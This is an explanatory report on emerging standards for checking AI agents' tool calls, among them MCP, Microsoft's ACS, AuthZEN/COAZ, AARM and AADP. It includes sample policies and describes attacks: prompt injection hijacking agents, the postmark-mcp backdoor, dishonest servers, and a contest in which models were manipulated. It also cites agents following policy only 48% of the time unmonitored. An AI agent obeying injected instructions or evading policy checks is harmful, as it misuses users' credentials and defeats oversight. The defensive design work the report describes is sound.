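# How infrastructure security standards converge, and whether rules for AI agents' actions will follow

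## What an action policy is and which parts of it can be shared

An action policy is a set of machine-readable rules that determine whether an AI agent may take an action it has proposed, such as sending an email, paying an invoice or deleting a file. Under these rules, the action may be allowed, blocked, changed or held for a person's approval. Action policies are part of infrastructure security, the protection of the servers, networks and office computers on which organisations run. In that field, open-source projects, vendors, large buyers and regulators have often turned controls that each company once built for itself into shared standards. Action policies do not yet have a shared standard. Teams that build AI agents have mostly written their own checks, and in 2026 at least half a dozen specifications are competing to replace them. The parts of a policy can become standard separately,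 so whether policies will converge depends on the part.

### Agents, tool calls and the Model Context Protocol

An agent is software in which an AI model chooses and carries out steps towards a goal. A language model alone only produces text. If asked to arrange a meeting, it can list the steps, but the user has to open the calendar, find the document and send the invitation (Granados, 2026). Tools remove that manual work. A tool is a function that another program offers to the model, with a name, a description and a list of its arguments. To use one, the model writes a structured request, known as a tool call, such as a request to run `send_email` with a particular recipient and text. The software around the model, not the model itself, executes the request, so the request can be checked before the action happens.

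The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic released as open source in November 2024, is a widely used format for these requests. According to the Agentic AI Foundation (2025), the industry body that hosts the protocol, developers had published more than 10,000 MCP servers a year later, and Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot supported it.

A tool call involves a host, a client and a server. The host is the application the user works in, such as a chat program or a code editor. It runs one or more clients, each connected to exactly one server, which offers the tools. The client first requests the server's list of tools, and the host gives that list to the model. The model selects a tool and fills in the arguments. The client then sends the server a `tools/call` message with the tool's name and arguments. The server runs the function and returns the result through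 the client to the model, which may propose another call.

Under the design principles in Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the full conversation stays with the host, and a server should not be able to read all of it or see into other servers. This protects privacy, but it also means that a mail server receives a recipient and a text without any sign that the agent had just read a confidential contract. The host has that information, and the protocol makes the host responsible for enforcing security policies and consent, but does not specify how. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the July specification that covers tool calls, recommends that a human should always be able to refuse a call, but does not prescribe how to arrange this.

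### Why a login does not settle whether a call should run

Organisations already limit what software can do by controlling its credentials. An API key is a secret string that a program presents to prove who it is. An access token also carries a list of permissions, called scopes. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has an optional scheme that uses access tokens, and its *Authorization* (2026) gives `files:read` and `files:write` as sample scopes. A scope permits a whole class of operations for as long as the token is valid.

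A company might have a rule that says, in plain words, *this agent may not email people outside the company*. In Google's published list of Gmail permissions, the scope `gmail.send` lets a program send email on the user's behalf, and other scopes cover reading, drafting and deleting. None of them limits the recipients. To enforce the rule using these scopes alone, the company would have to withhold every scope that allows sending, which would also stop the agent from emailing colleagues.

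A carefully designed server could do better, since MCP allows a server to work out the required scopes from the arguments of a particular request. It might require an extra permission for outside addresses. But each server would then need the rule in its own code, and it would still lack the conversation history, which can change whether a request is safe. When Microsoft introduced its Agent Control Specification in June 2026, it gave the example of a token for the messaging service Slack, which is harmless while the agent posts a meeting summary but dangerous once the agent has read a document marked confidential.

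Attackers make the problem worse because language models follow instructions they find in web pages, emails and calendar entries, and cannot reliably tell these apart from the user's own. An agent hijacked in this way acts with genuine credentials. Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, recommends credentials that expire quickly and a proxy that keeps secrets out of the agent's reach. In an interview for *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (Zorz, 2026), he conceded that neither stops a hijacked agent from misusing access it legitimately has. Writing the rule into the model's instructions does not help much either, because those instructions reach the model in the same stream of text as the attacker's, which is why the check has to sit outside the model.

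### Five things to agree on

To enforce the email rule, a program has to stop the proposed call, describe it to a policy engine (the program that evaluates the rules) and act on the engine's decision. These steps involve five separate choices.

| Layer | What it settles for the email rule |
|---|---|
| Interception point | Where the running system halts the `send_email` call |
| Decision request | How the system describes the call to the policy engine |
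| Policy language | The notation in which someone writes the rule |
| Names for actions and risks | Which tools count as email, and what counts as outside |
| Baseline | Whether many organisations adopt this rule as a minimum, and with which exceptions |

Every toolkit for building agents has its own hooks for checks, so a company that uses three toolkits has to write the same control three times. Common interception points would let a security team attach the control once. Microsoft has proposed eight, from the agent's start-up to its shutdown, including one just before a tool runs and one just after. Products that use all eight could still send different information to the policy engine, or handle a call differently when the engine doesn't respond, with some blocking it and others letting it through.

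What a check can catch depends on where it runs. An attacker published a package named postmark-mcp that impersonated the email company Postmark. By Postmark's account, the attacker built trust over 15 versions, then added a backdoor that sent a blind copy of users' emails to an outside server. The Stack's *Postmark MCP dupe was quietly sending emails to a third-party* reports that the package had about 1,500 weekly downloads before the firm Koi Security flagged the change, a single line of code added on 17 September 2025. A check on the call's arguments would have found a colleague's address and let the message through, because the server added the second recipient afterwards. Only a check on the message as it left the server could have applied the email rule. MCP also lets a server mark an argument for copying into the headers of the web request, where a network gateway can read it. This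 is awkward for email, because the specification advises against exposing personal data that way and a recipient's address is personal data.

The decision request has a finished standard, *Authorization API 1.0* (Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale, 2026), which divides the request into a subject, an action, a resource and an optional context. In the email case these might be the agent, `send_email`, the recipient's mailbox, and the fact that the agent has opened a confidential file. The policy engine returns true or false and can include an explanation. A company whose systems all used this form could replace its policy engine without changing the programs that enforce the decisions.

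The standard, however, fixes only the main fields of a request and leaves much of their content open. One product may put the recipient's address under the resource and another under the properties of the action, and an engine set up for the first will not find the address in a request from the second. Identity raises a similar problem. Thakker would give every agent its own identity, attach the identity of the person it works for, and allow only what both may do, but the request has a single subject and no field reserved for that person. The page for the OpenID Foundation's *AuthZEN Working Group*, which produced the standard, lists one draft that maps MCP calls onto the request and another for denials that a person may later lift. The second draft is needed because a true-or-false answer cannot express "ask a manager", whereas Microsoft's verdicts include warning and escalation.

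Policy languages are more mature than the other layers because they were first used for other kinds of software. The two that recur are Rego, the language of the open-source engine Open Policy Agent, and Cedar, which Amazon developed. A single language would let a company move its rules from one product to another and hire people who can already read them. The other layers don't require one. Gazitt and colleagues place the policy language outside their standard's scope, and Microsoft's documentation lists Rego, Cedar and custom engines as options behind the same interception points. A common language also doesn't guarantee that companies will write the same rule. The sample in Microsoft's *Tutorial 55* blocks "external" email by denying one named domain and allowing every other address, whereas a company that wanted to block all external email would allow only its own domains.

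Inconsistent tool names make it hard to write one rule for tools from several suppliers. MCP requires a tool's name to be unique only within its own server, so one supplier may offer `send_email` and another `messages.send`. A rule that lists only `send_email` will not apply to `messages.send`. If suppliers used shared names, one rule could cover every email tool.

Risks also need names, and MCP has four labels that a server can attach to a tool. They indicate whether the tool only reads, whether it can destroy something, whether repeating the call is safe, and whether it reaches outside parties. The last label is loosely defined, as the project acknowledged on its blog (Model Context Protocol, 2026). For a server on an employee's laptop, "external" may mean everything off that laptop, while for one inside a company's network it may mean only what lies outside the company. The email rule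 depends on that word. By March 2026 contributors had filed five proposals for further labels, including one that GitHub and OpenAI wrote together after finding gaps in production. The working group had not yet decided whether it wanted a few well-defined labels or a larger vocabulary. Developers of autonomous agents barely notice the labels because they rely on sandboxes, which confine a program so that it can do little damage, while large companies want many more labels. Agreeing on names would make rules portable, but a dishonest server could still label a destructive tool as harmless.

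The baseline is the only layer made of rules. One candidate is "No destructive tools without approval". Another is Thakker's suggestion that an agent may propose a change to a company's infrastructure, but the change must pass the same review as a human's before the agent applies it. With a shared baseline, organisations would not each have to work out their own minimum, and auditors would have something to check against. But organisations also have the most reason to differ on this layer. The email rule suits an agent that summarises internal meetings but would make a sales agent useless. Companies that adopt it must still each decide whether contractors, subsidiaries and an employee's private address count as outside.

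### Three routes to a standard

Wiegmann, de Vries and Blind distinguish three ways an industry arrives at a common solution in their 2017 research review, *Multi-mode standardisation*. On the market route, rival designs compete and users' choices usually leave one in place, as when VHS beat Betamax in home video. On the committee route, interested parties negotiate a single design before it reaches the market, and adoption stays voluntary. On the government route, a state uses its authority to impose a design, which it may have written itself or taken from elsewhere. Their example is the French state's definition of standard measurements in the eighteenth century. A large customer can also impose a design by contract, though only on its own suppliers, so the third route is best understood as legal or contractual mandate.

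A committee settles the conflict during design, and a party that dislikes the likely result can stall in the hope that the others give way. A market settles it only after the losers have built and sold products. Many influential standards, including the shipping container and the GSM system for mobile phones, took more than one route. In agent software, MCP has already spread through wide use, and the AuthZEN request came out of a committee. The *NLgov Profile for OpenID AuthZEN Authorization API 1.0.0*, from the Dutch government's IT agency, Logius, adapts the committee's text for national use, so a state can enter the process without writing its own standard.

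### What counts as convergence

Convergence is the process by which a common way of doing a job replaces rival ones. The practical test is substitution. Electropedia's *interchangeability* (2013), which takes its wording from an international guide to standards, defines the term as the ability of one product, process or service to replace another and fulfil the same requirements. For action policies, that means a company could replace one vendor's product with a rival's, keep its rules and get the same verdicts. A conformance test can check this with a fixed set of situations, each paired with the verdict that a correct product must return. Microsoft runs such a set against its software kits for two programming languages, .NET and Rust, and requires identical results. This is the right sort of test, but both kits come from Microsoft, so it would be evidence of convergence only if a competitor's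 product also passed.

Public support is much weaker evidence. Nearly fifty companies were listed as members of the Agentic AI Foundation at its launch, but membership does not oblige them to make their products interchangeable. Adoption of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) by competing AI products is stronger evidence, because a developer can write a server once and offer it to users of several products. But these products share only a way of sending calls, and each host still decides how to control them. Under the protocol's defaults, a host should treat an unlabelled tool as potentially destructive and open to the outside world, but the MCP project reported that clients vary in how strictly they follow these defaults. The same email server can therefore trigger a confirmation prompt in one product and send messages without one in another.

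## The specifications competing to govern agent actions

The proposals of 2026 start from different layers of the problem. Microsoft's Agent Control Specification (ACS) starts from the interception point, and the OpenID Foundation's AuthZEN group starts from the decision request. Other proposals start from a list of requirements for security products, a signed credential for the agent, or a running account of what the agent has spent. A company could combine several of these designs. They conflict mainly over which facts the policy engine receives and which answers it may give.

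### Where ACS halts an agent

Microsoft built ACS into its Agent Governance Toolkit, a set of seven open-source packages released in April 2026. The toolkit includes a policy engine, cryptographic identities for agents and a switch for shutting an agent down. According to Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit*, the toolkit attaches to hooks that agent frameworks already offer, such as LangChain's callback handlers and CrewAI's task decorators.

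ACS, which Microsoft (2026) announced on 2 June, defines a common contract above those hooks. Its eight interception points are at the start and end of the session, on the user's input, before and after each model call, before and after each tool call, and on the final answer.

At each interception point, the host stops and sends ACS a snapshot, a structured record that may include the user's identity, earlier tool calls and any approvals. A configuration file, the manifest, specifies which rule applies at that point. ACS then builds the canonical policy input, an object with a fixed layout. It contains the name of the interception point, the item under review (for a tool call, usually its arguments), the snapshot, details of the tool, and annotations. Annotations are findings from other programs, such as a classifier that looks for personal data. The policy engine evaluates the rule against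 this input, and ACS returns the verdict to the host, which must carry it out.

At the launch, Microsoft listed four verdicts: `allow`, `deny`, `warn` (which lets the action proceed with a warning) and `escalate` (which sends it for approval). A rule could also attach an effect, such as redacting part of a text. According to Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification (ACS)*, the edition inside the toolkit replaces effects with a fifth verdict, `transform`, which returns the altered text. Both editions are numbered 0.3.1-beta, but a company that writes a redaction rule for one would have to rewrite it for the other.

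ACS fails closed. If the policy engine crashes or returns something invalid, the verdict is `deny`, and an action that needs approval stays blocked when no approval system is available. This protects against errors but not missing facts. ACS keeps no state between calls, so a rule about sending confidential material works only if the host has tracked what the agent read and put a label in the snapshot. If the host omits the label, the rule may allow the message without raising an error.

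### The email rule in ACS

A manifest for the rule that an agent may not email people outside the company looks like this in outline:

```yaml
agent_control_specification_version: "0.3.1-beta"
tools:
  send_email:
    clearance: internal
policies:
  no_outside_mail:
    type: rego
    bundle: ./rules
    query: data.mail.verdict
intervention_points:
  pre_tool_call:
    policy: { id: no_outside_mail }
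    policy_target: "$.tool_call.args"
    tool_name_from: "$.tool_call.name"
```

The last block tells ACS to run the rule before every tool call and where in the snapshot to find the tool's name and arguments. Suppose an employee, Lee, has an agent that has just read a confidential file and now proposes to email Ana at a partner company. The policy engine would receive an input of roughly this form:

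```json
{
  "intervention_point": "pre_tool_call",
  "tool": { "name": "send_email", "clearance": ["internal"] },
  "policy_target": {
    "path": "$.tool_call.args",
    "value": { "to": "ana@partner.example", "body": "Draft terms" }
  },
  "snapshot": {
    "user": "lee@company.example",
    "ifc": { "source_labels": ["confidential"] }
  },
  "annotations": {}
}
```

The manifest only points to the rule. The rule itself is in a separate file, here in Rego, and could read:

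```rego
package mail

default verdict := {"decision": "allow"}

verdict := {"decision": "deny", "reason": "outside_recipient"} if {
    input.tool.name == "send_email"
    not endswith(input.policy_target.value.to, "@company.example")
}
```

Ana's address does not end in the company's domain, so the verdict is `deny`. A second condition, on `source_labels`, would loosen the rule to let the agent write to outsiders until it has read something confidential.

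The short rule also misses some outside recipients. It checks only the `to` field, so it doesn't catch an outsider in the copy field. If a tool accepts several addresses in one string, the rule also allows an outside address followed by an internal one, because the string still ends with an internal address. Whoever writes the rule has to know how each email tool lays out its arguments, which ACS does not standardise.

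Microsoft compares the verdicts of the .NET and Rust kits, but both kits run the same core program. Their agreement is therefore little evidence that a second team could use the written specification to build an engine that gives the same verdicts.

### Turning a tool call into an AuthZEN request

The AuthZEN Authorization API has the firmest formal status of these proposals. Members of the OpenID Foundation approved it in January 2026 by 81 votes to 1, with 25 abstentions (Jordan, 2026, *Authorization API 1.0 Final Specification Approved*). However, someone has to decide how the arguments of a Model Context Protocol (MCP) call map to the request's subject, action, resource and context.

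A companion draft, COAZ ("Compatible with OpenID AuthZEN"), gives that job to the tool's developer. Tulshibagwale and Olivier (2026) set out the first version in *AuthZen Profile for Model Context Protocol Tool Authorization*. The server includes a mapping in its description of the tool. When the agent calls the tool, the server or a gateway in front of it verifies the access token, fills in the mapping from the call's arguments and the token's contents, and sends the result to the policy engine. The tool runs only if the engine returns true. A broken mapping or an unreachable engine also blocks the call.

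For Lee's email, the request could be:

```json
{
  "subject":  { "type": "user", "id": "lee@company.example" },
  "action":   { "name": "send_email" },
  "resource": { "type": "mailbox", "id": "ana@partner.example" },
  "context":  { "agent": "https://agents.example/meeting-notes" }
}
```

A policy engine that holds the email rule returns false, and the agent receives an error message, so this rule still works when moved from ACS to AuthZEN. The milder rule about confidential files does not, because the mapping can use only the call and the token, and neither records what the agent has read. COAZ also lets the MCP client query the policy engine before making the call. The host could then add the label to the context, but the API has no agreed name for that field.

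The `warn` and `transform` answers are also lost, because AuthZEN allows only true or false. A vendor could put an instruction to redact the text in the explanation that accompanies the decision, but a rival's gateway would not be programmed to follow it.

Multiple recipients are a further problem because, under the February draft, the number of separate checks depends on how many entries the developer wrote into the mapping, not on how many values arrive in the call. A tool that copies a file can trigger one check for reading and another for writing, but an email to five people can trigger five checks only if the developer planned for exactly five. Otherwise, the mapping would have to pass the whole list in one field and rely on the rule to check each recipient.

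AuthZEN is stronger than ACS on identity. COAZ takes the user's identity from a token whose signature, issuer and expiry the gateway has checked, and it records the agent separately. In ACS, the host supplies the user's identity as part of the snapshot.

COAZ also requires more trust in the server, because the server writes the mapping. A dishonest email server could map the resource to a fixed internal address, whatever recipient the agent named. Gateways should check that a mapping is well formed, but this one would pass. Software that does not recognise COAZ ignores the mapping, so if no gateway or server on the route reads it, the token alone authorises the call.

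A contributor to the group's mailing list raised a more basic difficulty in *Updated COAZ proposal*, which is that the same tool call can become two different AuthZEN requests. For a tool that fetches files, the question might be whether the user may call the tool, with the file's location as context, or whether the user may read that file. Lee's email could likewise become a request to use `send_email` or to write to Ana's mailbox, and a rule written for one form would not match the other.

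A revision of 31 July deals with part of this. *Getting Cozy with COAZ* (Tulshibagwale and Olivier, 2026) presents a general framework and a separate binding for MCP. The binding gives every MCP method a default mapping, which a tool's developer may override. The first draft, from February, put constants in single quotation marks and treated everything else as an expression to evaluate, whereas the July example writes constants as plain text and marks each expression with a dollar sign. Developers who adopted the first draft therefore have to rewrite their mappings.

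### Waiting for approval

A company may want to require a manager's approval for an outside email instead of banning it. The *AuthZEN Access Request and Approval Profile* (AARP; McGuinness, 2026) handles this case with a "requestable denial", without adding a third answer to the API. The policy engine still returns false, but it adds an object showing that approval is possible, when the offer expires and which denied request it belongs to.

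The OpenID Foundation (2026) gives the example of an agent that tries to pay a supplier more than a set threshold and needs a manager's approval. The program that enforces the policy engine's decision submits an access request and receives a task handle, which identifies the pending case. The agent can then stop and resume hours or days later, even after a restart. Once the manager approves, the program asks the policy engine again, and the action runs only if the new answer is true. If the company changed its rules while the manager was deciding, the new rules would apply.

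AARP also covers agents that have to fill in a form to request approval. The software must not make up information that the form requires but it cannot obtain. The profile doesn't specify how managers find and answer pending requests, so this will differ between products. In ACS, approval begins with the `escalate` verdict, which tells the host to send the action to the approval system named in the manifest.

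### Session context, passports and budgets

Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM) is a list of requirements for security products. Errico (2026) published it to set a baseline before vendors' separate designs made products incompatible. An AARM product intercepts each of an agent's actions, keeps a record of the session, and checks the action against the company's policy and what the user asked for. It can then allow the action, deny it, modify it, require extra approval, or defer it until more information is available.

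Errico's classification separates the two versions of the email rule. Under a flat ban, sending outside email is forbidden whatever the circumstances. If outside email is normally acceptable but the agent has just read customers' personal data, sending it becomes a "context-dependent deny". Context can also permit an action that is blocked by default. For example, the product may allow the agent to delete database records when the user has asked it to clean up test data. A fourth category covers actions that cannot be judged from the available context, such as an agent changing credentials outside the usual maintenance window.

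The check may run in a gateway, in the agent's own software, in the operating system or through a vendor's integration. AARM does not prescribe a policy language or message format, so two conforming products may be unable to read each other's rules. AARM's *Conformance Requirements* sets six mandatory requirements for the basic level and three more for the extended one. Interception is fairly easy to test, since the action either ran or did not. It is harder to test whether a product judged the user's intention correctly, because two testers may interpret the same request differently.

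The Open Agent Passport, from APort Technologies, puts an agent's permissions into a signed credential. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) describes a passport that lists capabilities such as `payments.charge` with their limits, such as a maximum of $5,000 per transaction. A hook in the agent framework halts every tool call so that the policy engine can check it. The engine confirms that the passport is active and covers the capability, finds the matching "policy pack", and tests each of its rules against the call's arguments and the passport's limits. The library has 21 packs, including one for sending messages. The passport therefore provides both names for actions and actual rules that many companies might share, the two layers that ACS and AuthZEN leave mostly open.

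Uchibeke tested the design in a public contest with a $5,000 bounty, which produced 4,437 authorization decisions over 1,151 sessions. Attackers succeeded in manipulating the model 74.6% of the time under a permissive policy, while a comparable group failed in all 879 attempts under a restrictive one. The median decision took 53 milliseconds. Because the comparison changed the policy, it shows that strict rules outside the model can block attackers even when they manipulate the model, but not that this format works better than another with equally strict rules. The reference software did not yet support the specification's `ESCALATE` verdict.

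*The Agent Action Decision Protocol (AADP)* (Saha, 2026) proposes a way to enforce cumulative limits, such as a daily cap on payments. Suppose a company with a cap of €10,000 has made no payments yet that day, and two agents each propose a payment of €6,000 at the same moment. If the policy engine receives the same starting total with both requests, it will allow both, and the company will spend €12,000. Under AADP, the engine reserves €6,000 for the first request before answering it, then denies the second because only €4,000 remains.

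After acting, the agent's software must report what happened. If a permit has a deadline and no report arrives in time, the engine cancels the permit and releases the reserved money. If the software crashes after sending a payment but before recording the result, it must not retry the payment unless it can establish that the first attempt failed. ACS could receive the day's spending in its snapshot, but it keeps no memory between calls, so it could not reserve the money itself.

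AADP has six verdicts, including `propose` for actions that need approval and `dry_run` for rehearsals. An action on the fully automatic tier needs a registered means of reversal. Emails can't be unsent, so even a meeting summary to colleagues would go to a person for approval first. The draft is less clear about the next tier, where actions run automatically within a budget. Its abstract rules out autonomous execution for every irreversible action, but the detailed rule covers only the fully automatic tier.

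In most of these designs, the company writes the rules. In *Agent Operation Authorization* (Liu, Zhu and Krishnan, 2026), the agent proposes a rule for its own task, written in Rego. An authorization server shows the user a description in ordinary language and, after the user agrees, issues a token that refers to the rule and contains a record of the consent. The description and the rule can differ. In the draft's samples, the rule allows a transaction of up to and including 50, while the consent screen refers to items "under $50".

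### What MCP and Amazon's gateway check

The 28 July 2026 version of MCP tightened its use of OAuth, the common standard for giving a program limited access to a service. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* lists six refinements. Four help a client deal with the right authorization server, covering how it finds that server, checks which server sent a response, registers as a web or native application, and keeps each server's credentials separate. The other two support long tasks by clarifying how a client requests extra permissions without losing earlier ones, and how it obtains refresh tokens, which let it renew access without asking the user to log in again.

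These rules make it harder to use a token in the wrong place, but Lee's agent could follow all six and still email Ana. A separate MCP working group is looking at OAuth scopes for individual tools, according to the Model Context Protocol project's directory. A scope for `send_email` would have the same gap as Gmail's `gmail.send`, which allows email to any recipient.

Bedrock AgentCore, Amazon's service for running agents, sends tool calls through a gateway that checks each one against rules written in Cedar. A Cedar rule can test a call's arguments, so the email rule could require that the recipient match `*@company.example`. Cedar denies anything that no rule permits, and a rule that forbids an action overrides one that permits it. The gateway cannot check calls that the agent makes by another route. A customer who moves the rules to a different product has to reproduce the information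 that Amazon's gateway supplies to the rules.

### Status and testing

AuthZEN's API has the best evidence that independent products can work together. The OpenID Foundation's *AuthZEN shows enterprise readiness at Gartner IAM Summit* (2025) reports demonstrations with eight implementers, including Axiomatics, Cerbos, Thales and WSO2. *Why I built opa-authzen-interop* (2026), a post by the developer of a plugin for Open Policy Agent, reports that in April 2026 the plugin passed all 40 tests for single requests but could not yet handle several requests in one message. These tests cover the API but do not show that two products would turn the same tool call into the same request.

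The profiles are less settled. The AuthZEN group has adopted COAZ and AARP as working group drafts, agreeing to develop them. Each must still go through an implementer's draft before it can become final. AADP and Agent Operation Authorization have weaker standing. Both are individual submissions to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which standardises internet protocols and has endorsed neither. One of the five enforcement points in onedoor, AADP's reference software, breaks the protocol by reporting an action before it has happened.

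Other companies have begun to build around ACS. Geordie, which sells controls for agents, can import and export ACS policies. Aviatrix's *Containment Plugin for Microsoft Agent Control Specification* describes software that turns an ACS policy file into firewall rules. These rules can stop an agent from reaching a forbidden server, but they would not distinguish Ana from a colleague if both messages went through the same mail service. Airia (2026) announced in August that its gateway had achieved verified conformance with AARM. This is the vendor's own account, and it covers AARM's requirements, not whether customers could move their rules elsewhere.

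The table gives the latest dated milestone for each proposal.

| Proposal | Layers it fixes | Written by | Latest status | Independent implementations | Conformance tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACS | Interception points; decision request and verdicts. Accepts Rego, Cedar or a custom engine | Microsoft | Public preview, 0.3.1-beta, June 2026 | Partial: Geordie and Aviatrix use its policy files | Microsoft's tests of its own kits |
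| AuthZEN API 1.0 | Decision request | AuthZEN working group | Final, January 2026 | Several vendors | Shared interoperability tests |
| COAZ | Decision request for MCP calls | Tulshibagwale and Olivier, for the AuthZEN group | Adopted draft; revised July 2026 | None confirmed | Interoperability testing planned |
| AARP | Approval after a denied request | McGuinness, for the AuthZEN group | Adopted draft, June 2026 | None confirmed | Interoperability testing planned |
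| AARM | None in full; sets requirements for interception, context and verdicts | Errico; now a Cloud Security Alliance group | Version 1.0, February 2026 | Airia reports conformance | Two levels, nine requirements |
| Open Agent Passport | Interception before tool calls; request; rule format; action names; starter rules | Uchibeke, APort Technologies | Open specification, March 2026 | None confirmed | None confirmed; author's attack and speed tests |
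| AADP | Decision request, verdict and report | Saha | Individual IETF draft 01, valid to 21 February 2027 | None listed; one reference program | Reference program's own tests |
| Agent Operation Authorization | Policy language (Rego), plus a consent token | Liu, Zhu and Krishnan | Individual IETF draft 02, valid to 17 September 2026 | None confirmed | None confirmed |
| AgentCore policy | Interception at Amazon's gateway; policy language (Cedar) | Amazon | Commercial service, announced December 2025 | Amazon's service only; Cedar is open source | None confirmed |
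| MCP authorization | None of the five; governs access to servers | MCP project | Part of the July 2026 specification | Many products use MCP; support for the July rules unconfirmed | None confirmed |

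## Four views of what will happen

Most of these specifications are less than a year old, and the people who write, use or criticise them expect different outcomes. Some expect agent policies to converge as earlier security controls did. Others expect organisations to share common interfaces but keep their own rules. Several engineers at the IETF think it is too early for a standard, while critics of the large AI suppliers care most about who writes it.

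Few of these predictions include a date. In *What Makes for a Successful Protocol?*, a review of why some internet protocols spread and others did not, Thaler and Aboba (2008) advise waiting five to ten years before calling an average protocol a failure. The AuthZEN API became final in January 2026, so 2031 is the earliest fair date for testing any of the four predictions.

### Agent policy will converge as earlier controls did

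The first argument for full convergence is that teams are duplicating work. Microsoft found its customers combining classifiers, validations and custom checks across their code, and reported that "Every team had built some versions of this." At one company, a check might be in the model's instructions, application code, a text filter, one framework's hooks or a general policy engine, so the security team has no single place to write or audit its rules. Microsoft offers ACS as that place, and releases the code under the permissive MIT licence so that others can build on it.

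Suhas Nandakumar described a similar burden as an "n-squared" problem at an IETF meeting in Vienna on 23 July 2026, according to draft minutes that give speakers' names only provisionally (IETF, 2026). If ten frameworks each connect to ten services, developers may need 100 connectors. With a shared format, they need only 20 adapters, one for each framework and service. The meeting was about how agents communicate, not about action policy, but the same arithmetic applies to checks that teams rebuild for each pair of products.

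AuthZEN's co-chairs, David Brossard, Alex Olivier and Alex Babeanu, add an argument from precedent. In the OpenID Foundation's June announcement, Brossard said siloed, hard-coded authorization was already a problem in ordinary applications and AI was making it much worse. The Foundation presents the group's work as the next step after OAuth and OpenID Connect, the standard systems use to establish a user's identity. It says billions of people now use OpenID Connect across millions of applications.

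Advocates of AARM point to convergence that has already happened. The security newsletter Resilient Cyber, whose author is one of AARM's co-leads, notes that the makers of Claude Code, Cursor, Windsurf, Cline, GitHub Copilot and OpenClaw independently added hooks that stop an action before it runs. It also cites research in which agents complied with policy 48% of the time on their own and 93% of the time with a monitor outside the model. Those figures support checks outside the model, but they don't show that every company needs the same checks.

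The hooks are similarly limited as evidence, because they show only that six products put a check in the same place. Users still write the policies that run there. Full convergence also requires that teams were already writing much the same policies, and that free code makes it easier to adopt someone else's design than to keep their own. If both conditions hold, by 2031 a company should be able to move its rules between rival products and get the same verdicts in a test that neither vendor controls. The prediction fails if customers still have to rewrite their rules when they change vendors.

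### Only the interfaces will converge

One view is that common interfaces can spread because organisations can adopt them without agreeing on what an agent may do. For example, two companies with opposite email rules can use the same format to ask a policy engine for a decision.

Several speakers in Vienna applied this reasoning to agent communication. According to the IETF minutes, Artur Hecker didn't want the protocol to define how context is structured for particular uses, because otherwise the work would never finish. He thought the group should attempt at most some descriptive information with pointers to blocks of content that the protocol would not interpret. Brian Trammell asked for the smallest set of basic operations that would make the new parts work. Justin Richer wanted the framework to describe slots that identity and authorization groups would fill. None of them predicted what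 would happen to companies' own rules, but Hecker's point also applies to a rule about confidential files, because companies define "confidential" differently.

Microsoft and AuthZEN's chairs are closer to this position than their talk of a common standard suggests. ACS leaves the rules to each organisation, and the OpenID Foundation stresses that an organisation's policy remains the final authority even after a manager has approved an action. Both groups therefore predict that organisations will enforce rules in a common way but still set their own.

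AARM goes further. According to Resilient Cyber, a conforming product must treat data as highly sensitive unless it has been classified, and must deny or flag an action if it cannot verify who is behind it. A company might reasonably want to make these choices itself.

Some rules do look universal. Resilient Cyber gives deleting a production database as an example of an action that a product should always block. Each company still has to identify which of its databases are in production, but a baseline could set the rule and let companies supply the list. The boundary between a shared interface and a local rule is therefore less clear than this view requires.

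On this view, rival products will probably accept the same decision requests in 2031, but no baseline will have spread among organisations that are free to refuse it. The view would be wrong if most companies had adopted a default set of rules and left it largely unchanged, or if each vendor still had its own request format.

### It is too early to standardise

The Vienna meeting was meant to help the IETF decide whether to form a working group on agent communication. Supporters of the group warned that the field would fragment without shared protocols. Grace Rachmany replied that one could equally call the fragmentation "early-phase experimentation". She later asked how quickly the IETF could change course if it chose the wrong framework, given how fast AI develops.

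According to the IETF minutes, Stephen Farrell objected that the authorization information agents would pass around is very complicated, and that no proof of concept shows anyone can handle it safely. He suggested dropping the framework, letting others build a proof of concept, and then deciding which gaps the IETF should fill.

Richard Barnes questioned whether the problem needed a protocol. The proposal included a session layer that could pause and resume an agent's work, and Barnes observed that none of the established protocols for web pages, email, domain names or secure connections does this. He suspected that pausing and resuming was a job for application developers. A developer can correct an application without the cooperation that changing a protocol requires from everyone who uses it.

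MCP was also changing during the discussion. Maxwell Gerber pointed out that its next version, due five days later, would remove sessions. Jonathan Rosenberg, by contrast, took MCP's difficulties with sessions as evidence that a new protocol was needed. Most respondents favoured forming a group, but they rejected its proposed scope by 124 to 38.

Farrell was talking about authorization information that crosses several agents and organisations. His objection applies more directly to designs that carry a user's consent or an agent's history from one organisation to another than to a check that a company runs on its own agent before the agent sends an email.

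The main reply to the case for waiting is that standards become harder to repair later. *From TCP/IP to MCP* (Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond, 2026) gives an example from MCP's history. In March 2025 the protocol added optional OAuth support that relied on clients registering themselves with servers automatically. A study cited in the paper found flaws in this registration on 96.6% of the servers tested. The November 2025 version moved to another method but kept the old one as a fallback so that existing software would still work. The same example can also support Farrell's side, since MCP had adopted a method that most developers could not implement safely.

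Waiting also allows whichever design is already popular to become the standard. *The Internet of Physical AI Agents* (2026) warns that proprietary protocols could become dominant and fix the main design choices before the field matures. It cites QUIC, Google's protocol for moving data across the internet, which needed years of standardisation and significant redesign before it became a common foundation. QUIC is a fairly reassuring precedent, however, because its early popularity did not prevent that redesign.

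If the sceptics are right, by 2031 most of the 2026 specifications will have been replaced by other designs or changed so much that early adopters had to rewrite their policies. COAZ's mappings already changed in this way between February and July. The sceptics would be wrong if many competing agent products still used AuthZEN's API in its 2026 form.

### The main question is who writes the standard

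Some critics think who controls a standard matters more than its timing. Bucknall and colleagues examined the governance of MCP. Eight companies appoint all but one member of the host foundation's board, and two lead maintainers hold their posts for life. Bucknall and colleagues worry that MCP's leaders could favour their own models or infrastructure, block features that help competitors, or leave out security measures that do not suit their employers, though they do not claim that anyone has abused this power.

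They consider two defences of the arrangement. The first is that a small leadership keeps the design coherent while the project grows quickly. They answer that the governance documents set no time limit on these arrangements, apart from a three-year start-up period at the foundation. The second is that unhappy contributors can copy the open code and start a rival project. They argue that a rival would struggle in practice because many of its potential backers already support MCP through the foundation. They also concede that concentrated power might improve security if the leaders chose to impose it.

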